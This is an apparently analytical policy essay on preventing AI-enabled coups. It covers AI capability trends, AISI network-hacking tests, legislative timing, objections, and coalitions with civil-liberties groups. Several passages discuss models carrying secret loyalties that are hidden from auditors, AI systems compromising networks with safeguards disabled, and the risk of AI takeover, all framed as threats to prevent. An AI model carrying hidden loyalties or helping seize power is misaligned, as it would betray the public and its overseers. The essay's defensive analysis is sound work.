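Measured progress is more informative. METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

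This pace has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. By early March a new model had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The new score was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

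The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

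Tests may also overstate what AI does in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real use improved at METR's pace, it would trail the tests by about 18 months. Naam argues that real use is improving more slowly than that, so the gap is growing.

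AI models' hacking ability has advanced quickly too. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had simulated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed to compromise it. However, the conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

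Neither METR's results nor AISI's show that AI could seize a state. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and METR credits a model with a task length if it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. A plotter probably gets one attempt, and no program can check in advance whether a general will believe a forged order. METR also found models weaker at work that requires judgment. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

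Breaking into a network is also only one part of a coup. The plotter must keep other armed forces from intervening and then hold power for days or years. That may take persuasion or robot soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that building robots able to match people at all physical tasks will require significant technical progress. The evidence does not show that these abilities are close, but it makes it risky to plan as though they were decades away.

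### The lead time for a rule

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and recent acts have become law in December. A proposal that misses the 2026 act could pass in December 2027. If the Pentagon then took a year to write detailed rules, those rules would take effect in December 2028, 24 months after the proposal.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 6.7 times in 24 months (24/3.6) and grows roughly a hundredfold. The table also shows two slower rates. One of them, a doubling every six months, is slightly faster than the trend Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025.

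| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Increase | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 times | 430 hours, or 11 weeks |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 times | 108 hours, or less than three weeks |

These extrapolations are not forecasts, because progress could slow and equal multiples do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that extending AI time horizons from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration appears mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The acceleration may not extend to persuasion or political strategy.

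Even in the slowest case, though, AI would be considerably more capable when the rule took effect than when lawmakers drafted it. If they waited to start drafting until AI could clearly help with a coup, they would probably finish too late.

Rapid progress also supports the claim that rules written now will not fit later. A law that applied only to models above a particular test score could be obsolete within a year, but rules about who may give an order can last much longer. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is worded broadly enough that it probably covers robots, while the narrower 1998 ban on ordering tax audits may not cover software. Drafters can choose broad wording. A requirement that several people approve the use of armed robots in the capital makes sense whether the robots' software has a time horizon of 27 hours or 2,700. Detailed standards for testing a model's loyalty will become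 outdated sooner, so a technical body should be able to revise them every year.

### Whether power will stay distributed anyway

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might not become extremely concentrated. AI may not get much better at skills such as persuasion. AI companies may stay close in capability and keep selling good models to everyone. Voters, courts and journalists have power and will fight to keep it. Would-be plotters may hesitate to rely on AI that could act against them.

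Whether AI companies stay close together depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

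Lifland and his co-authors, who write for the AI Futures Project, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, the one who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

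In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that AI will automate research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. AI companies need computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so a shortage of chips could hold them back once AI supplies most of the labor. Progress has already doubled in speed without reaching that limit, which he thinks rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument but not a later shortage of computing power. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

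If Davidson's doubts are right, one developer might not pull far ahead, and exclusive access would be less dangerous. Singular loyalty would remain a danger, because a president could order the army to buy obedient drones from any of five equally good suppliers. Forethought says that a single leading project would make the risk significantly higher, but that the risk would still be serious with several. The possibility that power stays distributed is therefore a reason to doubt some of the tasks, especially those meant to limit a developer that pulls far ahead, but military AI would still need rules.

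### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Someone might accept that the danger is near and still think the work cannot succeed. They might argue that anyone powerful enough to stage a coup could also remove the safeguards against it, that legislatures are too slow to pass better ones, and that the forces concentrating power may be too strong for any safeguard to matter.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it says one person can't remove government oversight or technically enforced contract terms. This argument is convincing for oversight by Congress and the courts, provided they are willing to use their powers. It is less convincing for contract terms, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its own at the Pentagon. The argument also doesn't apply to most rules on civilian agencies' AI,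 which a president can revoke alone.

Forethought also argues that safeguards are harder to remove if they reduce efficiency only slightly and their supporters have made a convincing case for them. They may prevent a leader from considering a coup, because some leaders would consider one only if they saw a clear opportunity. Removing safeguards in public also warns opponents. Suppose a president must remove five safeguards, and each removal has a 20 percent chance of provoking enough resistance to stop him. If these chances are independent, he removes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In practice, each success might discourage the next group of objectors, which would improve his chances.

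The complaint about slow legislatures is largely true. Even after a scandal, reform can take years. The Senate created the Church Committee to investigate abuses by intelligence agencies in January 1975, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which grew out of its work, did not become law until October 1978.

Forethought replies that it is easier to add a provision to the annual defense and intelligence bills than to pass a separate law. Crises and scandals also create opportunities for people who have a proposal ready, and lawmakers have more reason to scrutinize a president from the other party. The annual bills could realistically be used to set rules for armies and intelligence agencies. They are less suited to controlling how a company's chief executive uses a model internally, although they can set conditions on what the Pentagon buys. A must-pass bill can also include a provision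 that gives a president more control over AI, so people trying to prevent coups have to check these bills for such provisions as well as propose their own.

A harder objection to answer is that some forces push toward the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours accepts that if an enormous burst of progress gave one developer exclusive access to godlike AI, that developer would arguably decide what happened next. Laws passed beforehand might then achieve little. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody yet knows whether this will happen, and that safeguards could work if the lead is smaller.

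Its more hopeful argument is that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today. Suppose five rivals are equally likely to end up in control. Each is four times as likely to be ruled as to rule, so he does better by agreeing to limits unless ruling would be more than four times as good for him as being ruled would be bad. But if one rival's chance of ruling rises to 80 percent, he does better without limits if ruling would be more than a quarter as good as being ruled would be bad. A bargain is therefore easiest to reach before anyone has a clear lead, and waiting until the danger is obvious could make it impossible. A bargain also requires the rivals to see what is happening, which they may not if one of them conceals his progress.

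### Whether the work could make a coup more likely

Warnings about coups could give power-seekers ideas and provoke opposition from people who would gain from concentrated power. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends work that plotters would find hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits, rather than detailed descriptions of how to seize power. The necessary caution depends on the subject. Presidents already know the value of an obedient army, but a tested technique for hiding an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors could be new to a chief executive. Researchers could publish how well their detection methods work and share such hiding techniques only with trusted auditors.

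A more serious danger is that people who expect a rival to seize power may try to do so first. In an invented example, a leader values seizing power at 10, a failed attempt at −20 and living under a rival at −100. If any attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, attempting a coup is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 to him. If he thinks his rival will make an attempt with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100 × 0.3 × *p*, or −30*p*. Attempting a coup is therefore better for him if *p* is above about 37 percent, even though he would prefer that nobody tried.

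Public warnings could raise *p* past that point. But if safeguards cut everyone's chance of success to 10 percent, an attempt is worth −17 to him and waiting is worth −10 at worst, so he never does better by moving first. It is therefore better to publicize the danger with a specific safeguard than without one.

Safeguards can also weaken one contender and strengthen another. Government oversight may make it harder for company leaders to seize power but easier for officials. If each group had a 2 percent chance of staging a successful coup, a measure that cut the company leaders' chance to 1 percent and raised the officials' to 3 percent would leave the total risk unchanged. A political leader who took the warnings seriously might install his allies at the AI companies and describe this as coup prevention. The best protection is to divide new powers among several independent bodies.

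### Coups and other dangers from AI

Concentrated power could reduce some other risks. 80,000 Hours notes that a single developer would have no competitors pressuring it to neglect safety, that a world under one government could not have a war between great powers, and that fewer people would have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. Someone who considers these risks much worse than a coup might conclude that preventing coups is harmful.

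The trade-off depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. In his argument from neglect, Davidson supposed that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that assumption, a measure that lowered the chance of a coup by five percentage points would do net harm if it raised the chance of an AI takeover by more than half a point. If the two were equally bad, the measure would do net harm only if it raised the chance of an AI takeover by more than five points.

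A critic could go further and argue that a coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers. Even if a coup alone were only a tenth as bad as a takeover, and the chance of a takeover without a coup were 20 percent, the coup would have to cut that chance nearly in half to be the better outcome. If the loss from a takeover is 1, the expected loss without a coup is 0.2. With a coup that leaves a chance *r* of a later takeover, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − *r*) + *r*, which exceeds 0.2 when *r* is above about 11 percent.

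A coup probably would not do so. The plotter would have to trust AI systems with great power while few people could check them, and the race between countries could continue. But if the systems could have taken control themselves and instead handed it to the plotter, that would be some evidence that developers had solved misalignment. 80,000 Hours also points out that the struggle for concentrated power could make rivals take greater risks with AI. It considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear, and says there are other ways to manage them, such as regulation, international agreements and technical work on alignment.

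Many measures do not involve the trade-off. An audit that finds a loyalty a chief executive planted in a model may also find a goal the model developed by accident. But sharing a dangerous capability does involve the trade-off, because the capability could leak. People working to prevent coups therefore have to assess each measure separately.

Some people think the better remedy is to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until researchers know how to make it safe. A ban does not appear in 80,000 Hours' list of remedies. If governments could enforce a ban worldwide, it would do more than any audit to prevent a developer from gaining exclusive access to AI with superhuman strategic ability. It would also reduce the risk of AI takeover without requiring anyone to trust a president or a chief executive.

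But plotters may not need superintelligence. A president could misuse obedient drones and cheap surveillance that are far less capable, so a ban would have to cover much weaker systems to prevent every AI-enabled coup. If governments exempted their own military projects, or one country cheated, the ban could create the exclusive access it was meant to prevent. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments also have very little time to negotiate. A verified halt would be a better remedy for runaway progress than most of the proposals here, but countries would still need rules for the drones and surveillance systems they already have.

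### Tasks that survive the objections

The proposed tasks differ in how much they depend on future progress, how easily a leader could undo them, and how they could backfire.

| Task | Useful with the AI of late 2026? | Could one leader undo it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban on ordering tax audits to software | Yes | No, if Congress passes it | Few obvious ones |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies and agencies | Yes | No, if Congress passes it | Mistaken or malicious reports |
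| Give Congress and its auditors technical staff and AI tools | Yes | No, but a majority in Congress could | Leaks of classified material |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Yes, and useful against spies | Yes, unless outside auditors have legal rights | Government pressure on developers |
| Require several approvals before armed robots operate at home | Increasingly, as armies buy drones | No, if Congress passes it | Slower response to a real attack |
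| Share the most powerful capabilities among several bodies | Partly; more if one developer pulls ahead | Often | Leaks and theft |
| Support frontier developers in several democracies | Partly; more if one country pulls ahead | Not easily, once they exist | A faster AI race |
| Design safeguards for a single government AI project | Only if a merger is likely | Yes, until lawmakers adopt them | Making a merger more tempting |

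The audit-law change, whistleblower protection and better technical support for Congress hold up against all three objections, because they would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped and they give companies and presidents little new power. Audits for hidden loyalties also hold up if independent auditors have a legal right to carry them out, although current methods may miss a well-hidden loyalty. The case for starting early is strongest for rules on armed robots, since they take years to write and would be much harder to pass once a leader commanded an obedient robot force.

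The case for a wide network of frontier developers depends much more on disputed forecasts. The case is strong if automated research is about to give one company or country a lasting lead, which Lifland and his colleagues think is plausible. If computing power limits progress and rivals keep up, the extra risk of theft and racing may not be worth taking. Sharing access with a few trusted bodies is easier to adjust, because those bodies can admit more members as a developer's lead grows.

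A plan for a single government project would also be useful only if an uncertain event happened, in this case the government merging the leading developers. If a team of five could write the plan in a year at $200,000 each, it would cost $1 million. At a 5 percent chance of a merger, that is equivalent to paying $20 million for a plan that is certain to be needed, which is still small compared with what the project would cost.

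## Bringing in democracy and civil-liberties organizations

Most of the tasks that withstand these objections are jobs for lawyers, lobbyists and investigators, such as drafting the amendment on tax audits, persuading Congress to protect whistleblowers, and suing agencies that hide how they use AI. A few dozen AI researchers are poorly suited to this work, but organizations that defend democracy and civil liberties do it routinely. Forethought therefore proposes a nonpartisan coalition of AI safety advocates, constitutional lawyers, civil-liberties groups, defense intellectuals and national-security think tanks. It would probably help most with surveillance and government records, and least with hidden loyalties, which few of these groups seem to have studied.

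### Members, lawyers and allies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has more than 1.5 million members, which helps it bring lawsuits. Americans can sue in federal court only if they have standing, meaning the defendant has harmed them or soon will. An association can usually sue on behalf of a member who has standing. If an agency secretly searched the data of one in every 1,000 Americans, chosen at random, its targets would include about 1,500 ACLU members. A research group of a dozen people would probably have no member with standing.

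The ACLU would still have to show that the search happened. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the ACLU's clients could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Later that year Edward Snowden leaked an order for the phone records of Verizon customers. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized collecting the records in bulk.

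These organizations also have allies that AI researchers mostly lack, including legislators in both parties, unions and volunteers who watch polling places. Such allies could help bring a crowd to a legislature at short notice, which AI researchers have no means of doing. In Seoul, civilians who blocked soldiers helped lawmakers reach the chamber and vote.

### The briefs in Anthropic's case

Parts of the coalition came together in 2026, when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Protect Democracy, a legal and advocacy group, filed an amicus brief for dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity (*Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, 2026). Such briefs let outsiders give a court their views. The group also joined more than 30 former defense officials and technology-policy leaders in asking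 Congress to investigate. The signatories included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group.

Support came from the right as well as the left. The free-speech group FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends rights online, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) with the libertarian Cato Institute and a technology-industry group. Hwang and Roland (2026) argued more narrowly in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, written on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation. They accepted that the Pentagon has substantial power over supply-chain risks but argued that Congress had set procedures for using it. Law360 also lists briefs from the main federal employees' union and from Catholic moral theologians. Anthropic then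 won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit, and it is hard to tell whether the briefs affected either result.

The groups could agree because they were opposing a government that had punished a company. But the democracy and civil-liberties groups do not want to rely on companies for protection. EFF (2026) wrote that leaving people's privacy largely to Big Tech is "something no one wants", and Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and government ethics, said updating surveillance law is a job for Congress rather than contract negotiators. If the next dispute were about a chief executive who had secretly taken control of a model, the industry groups might well leave the coalition.

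The scientists' argument about weapons may also become outdated. They wrote that the best current AI can't safely or reliably choose and kill targets by itself. Once it can, their objection will no longer apply, but the danger of a coup will remain.

### Work that already makes a coup harder

These groups have done the most work on surveillance. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) came with a brief on what AI could do with data the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it bought location data from American phones, which its staff could search with only internal approval. Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and follow any of them elsewhere. The military also acquired data from a Muslim prayer app and a dating app. Where the data does not identify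 a phone's owner, AI can work out who it is. The ACLU and CDT support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban such purchases, making it harder for someone plotting a coup to find opponents.

Democracy and civil-liberties organizations also already work on emergency powers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, keeps a public guide to more than 100 powers that a president gains by declaring a national emergency. Its lawyers have long argued that emergencies should end unless Congress votes to continue them. According to a lecture on the website of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, crises such as attacks by autonomous weapons will expand these powers. If so, requiring a vote by Congress may become more valuable as AI improves.

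Groups outside the United States have won cases that could serve as models. In 2020 the British group Liberty helped a Cardiff man, Ed Bridges, persuade the Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In Greece, Homo Digitalis and other groups complained about automated surveillance in camps for asylum seekers, and in 2024 the data-protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000. Both cases restrained a government's use of AI without relying on forecasts about superintelligence.

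### Small changes and gaps

Some other projects would help prevent coups if they covered one more question. The Brennan Center, for example, estimates that the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI programs since 2016, excluding secret ones. According to Wilkins's *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the center warns that rushing untested AI into use could cause "excessive civilian harm" and infringe civil liberties. The center's researchers could also ask how many soldiers each program would let a commander do without.

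Protect Democracy's *AI for Democracy Action Lab* brings engineers and lawyers together to build civic tools. The group also writes in *Technology, data & democracy* that governments and others are deploying technology without the guardrails needed to prevent "the consolidation of government power", which is close to Forethought's own language. The right-hand column below contains suggestions rather than the groups' plans.

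| Current work | Small change |
|---|---|
| Brennan Center's research on military AI | Count the people whose cooperation each system makes unnecessary |
| Protect Democracy's civic tools | Build one that helps congressional staff search logs of government AI use |
| Revolving Door Project's tracker of federal AI | Record who can give each system orders and who can stop it |
| ACLU and CDT's work on purchased data | Ask which purchases would help someone locate judges, legislators and officers |

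The gaps in these groups' work mostly concern the armed forces and the inside of AI companies. The ACLU and CDT called autonomous weapons a matter of significant public importance but left them out of their brief. None of these groups appears to have published rules for what military robots should do when the president and Congress disagree, or a plan for detecting a loyalty that a chief executive has hidden in a model. AI researchers would have to do much of that work.

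### Why these groups may decline

Many people in these organizations doubt that extremely capable AI is coming soon, or think focusing on it distracts from people AI is harming now. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 funders, researchers and advocates in the summer and fall of 2025. Fewer than a tenth (at most three people) said they prioritized superintelligent or runaway AI. The sample leaned toward funders of work on near-term harms, so the share in the wider field may be higher.

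One interviewee described a "missing middle" between people who work on existential risk and expect AI to change everything, and people who work on fairness and mostly think AI isn't very good. Progress in 2026 should have weakened the second group's doubts. Another interviewee made an argument that does not depend on how capable AI is. The distinction between present harm and existential risk can feel abstract to people who lose jobs or suffer discrimination because of AI. This interviewee feared that in the near future a narrow group would use AI to concentrate power and reduce everyone else's agency, which is close to Forethought's concern.

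The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, shares that fear but wants a different remedy. It calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress", and says talk of existential risk is often disconnected from people's material lives. It wants campaigns about data centers, companies that use AI to set prices and wages, and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which it says was really meant to centralize power. It also wants to organize workers and look for ways to improve society "without AI at the center".

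Forethought, by contrast, wants Congress and the courts to use more AI to keep up with the president. AI Now could object that this makes both branches dependent on the companies whose power it wants to reduce. Forethought could reply that weaker companies would do little to restrain a president with an obedient robot army, and might be easier for him to control. The two organizations could still work together to keep human officials in sensitive posts and to expose how agencies use AI, even if they disagree about whether Congress should use more of it.

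Distrust of the industry goes beyond strategy. One of Shevin and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies had co-opted conferences for "ethics washing". Industry-linked money can raise the same suspicion. OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants were unrestricted, but a watchdog that accepted one might find it harder to convince people of its independence from OpenAI. Funders of AI safety can face similar doubts. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.

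The distrust is partly mutual. When the Future of Life Institute invited proposals on concentrated power, it discouraged any that dismissed rapid progress in AI or just did more of what existing groups do. That was reasonable for a funder seeking new ideas, but a civil-liberties group that doubts AI will progress rapidly and wants money for more lawsuits would probably not have applied.

Technical skill is scarce too. An interviewee who used to judge whether social media algorithms would subvert democracy said nobody knows how to do it. But the Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 fellowships on AI safety and policy, so many people evidently want to do this work. A group that can't match AI companies' salaries could perhaps host a fellow for a year.

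Partisanship may be harder to overcome. Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026) urges readers to make the Trump administration "politically own" the harms of its AI policy, so Republicans may disregard the project's findings even when they are correct. A coalition could have a neutral body, such as a university, publish the facts and leave each member to campaign as it likes.

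Civil-society groups also have reason to fear retaliation. A new Florida law lets five state officials designate an American organization as a terrorist group without charging it with a crime. According to the ACLU, which represents the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the council and its state chapter had to stop operating in Florida on 5 November 2026 after officials designated them. Both groups are appealing. A coalition that depended on one organization for its lawyers could lose them the same way just when it needed them, so coalition members should keep separate funds and their own copies of shared records.

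Finally, some people reject coalitions. A few of Shevin and colleagues' interviewees thought funders who push groups to cooperate encourage groupthink and reduce the money that reaches good organizations. Working together on particular tasks would avoid much of this problem, because a group could help with a lawsuit without adopting anyone else's views about AI.

### The money on this side

Foundations that support democracy and civil liberties have far more money for AI than the few funders who focus on power grabs. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative by ten foundations in October 2025. The initiative averages $100 million a year, 25 times the Future of Life Institute's entire program on concentrated power. Democracy is one of its five priorities. Security is another, but the announcement's examples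 are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

The first pooled grants came on 12 May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's announcement shows that only $8 million of the $18 million went to named recipients. Ten organizations, including AI Now and CDT, received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project to discuss AI with communities in public libraries. None of the grant descriptions mentions coups or military AI. The other $10 million is for an open call that Humanity AI planned to launch in the summer but apparently had not opened by early December. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says the call will favor organizations led by the communities closest to AI's effects, so a new group of constitutional lawyers might not be a strong candidate.

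Europe's pool is smaller. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organizations in 27 countries, according to its *About Us* page. It has recently grown faster, raising €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months (*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*). But its latest €2 million, offered in *Call for proposals*, is for changing how people talk about data centers, jobs and young people's lives.

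If Humanity AI spent 1 percent of its budget on preventing coups, that would be $1 million a year, enough for a team of five. Its funders could pay for a tracker of government AI or a lawsuit over hidden records without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

### Joint projects

Forethought thinks civil-society projects are easy to start because they need no one's permission, but is unsure how much difference they would make, especially where information is classified.

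The most obvious first step is a better tracker of government AI. Forty-one federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, but the Revolving Door Project found that the FBI had listed only 50, although its AI chief told a conference that it had 139. If every agency left out the same share, the true total would be about 10,000. The FBI is probably more secretive than most agencies, but the public lists also omit most military and intelligence uses. AI researchers could help decide which entries matter. A tool that ranks officials by loyalty is more important than a chatbot that answers tax questions, even if the chatbot has a thousand times as many users.

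Systematic records requests would fill some of the gaps. The Revolving Door Project's tracker cites a WIRED report that the housing department withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to choose which rules and contracts to cancel. The department's reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". Neither is an exemption in the law, although the law protects some internal deliberation. Researchers know which documents to ask for, such as a system's standing instructions and any request to a vendor to weaken its guardrails, and lawyers know how to sue when an agency refuses.

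A coalition would need only about two full-time lawyers for this work. Sending one request to each of the 41 agencies every three months would mean 164 requests a year. At five hours per request, plus a 150-hour lawsuit over every tenth one, the work would take about 3,200 hours a year.

The documents could also supply evidence for test cases. A good plaintiff would be someone who suffered a clear loss, such as a civil servant who lost her job because an AI system judged her disloyal. Such a case is easy to imagine, because DOGE staff reportedly tested a Meta model on federal workers' replies to an offer to resign. But a badly chosen case can make the law worse. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives the Pentagon a stronger basis for excluding vendors than it had before the lawsuit.

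The groups could combine their skills before a crisis by drafting model legislation, starting with existing bills. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the HALO Act would turn several Pentagon policies into law, including a ban on using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities. The ban would also apply when the military helps other federal agencies, an arrangement a president might use to direct military AI at Americans. The bill would protect people who report misuse.

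Waivers are a likely weakness in military AI legislation. One expert told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in two such bills could make the bills meaningless. Another called the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress. Requiring the defense secretary to sign a waiver is no protection if he is part of a coup plot. Civil-liberties lawyers and defense specialists could draft a bill that allows waivers for operations abroad but never for force or surveillance at home.

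Forethought proposes a pledge in which AI company researchers would back their demands with boycotts. It says that having each person sign separately would avoid antitrust problems. Suppose a company has a contract to build a system for controlling armed robots. The project needs 50 people, and 2,000 employees could do the work. Even if 90 percent refused, 200 would remain, so more than 97.5 percent would have to refuse to stop the project directly. But if 200 people threatened to leave the company, it might give up the contract to keep them.

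Something like this happened at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the staff, protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let its contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, according to the Revolving Door Project's tracker. A pledge therefore needs signatories at most of the capable companies. The brief from scientists at OpenAI and Google shows that some employees of different companies would act together.

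### The atomic scientists

Forethought's model for the researchers' coalition is the Federation of American Scientists. Late in 1945 the Army backed a bill that would have let military officers hold the top posts in a new atomic energy agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists who had built the bomb organized against it, explained the technology to legislators and the public, and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. McMahon's bill, which President Truman signed in August 1946, gave control of atomic energy to five civilian commissioners.

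The physicists had expertise that Congress needed, and they acted before the new institutions were firmly established. AI researchers have similarly needed expertise and, for now, can probably still act early enough. But the physicists succeeded mainly by lobbying for a law, whereas Forethought's pledge depends on researchers refusing to work. Forethought cites their high salaries as a sign of bargaining power. They will lose that power if AI can do their jobs, which suggests that they should use it soon.

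The physicists also had a simpler target, because the government owned the whole atomic program and one law could reorganize it. By contrast, several private companies build frontier AI, and government agencies buy it through many separate contracts.

The largest difference is that civilian control of atomic energy under the 1946 act restrained the generals but did nothing to stop a president from misusing the bomb. The president appointed the commissioners and could order them to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The act also removed a foreign check by cutting Britain off from most American atomic information, despite wartime promises of cooperation. A similar law for AI would make a coup by a general harder but would not prevent one by a president. The researchers' coalition would therefore need to ask for a share of control for people whom the president can't dismiss, which the atomic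 scientists did not win.

The federation's later work may be a better model. Its Nuclear Information Project uses open sources to publish yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals, and Forethought calls it the gold standard for such tracking. Software is harder to count than warheads because it can be copied in minutes, and copies look the same whatever their instructions. A comparable project for military AI would have to track contracts, data centers and command arrangements instead, and would need both former officers and computer scientists to interpret them.
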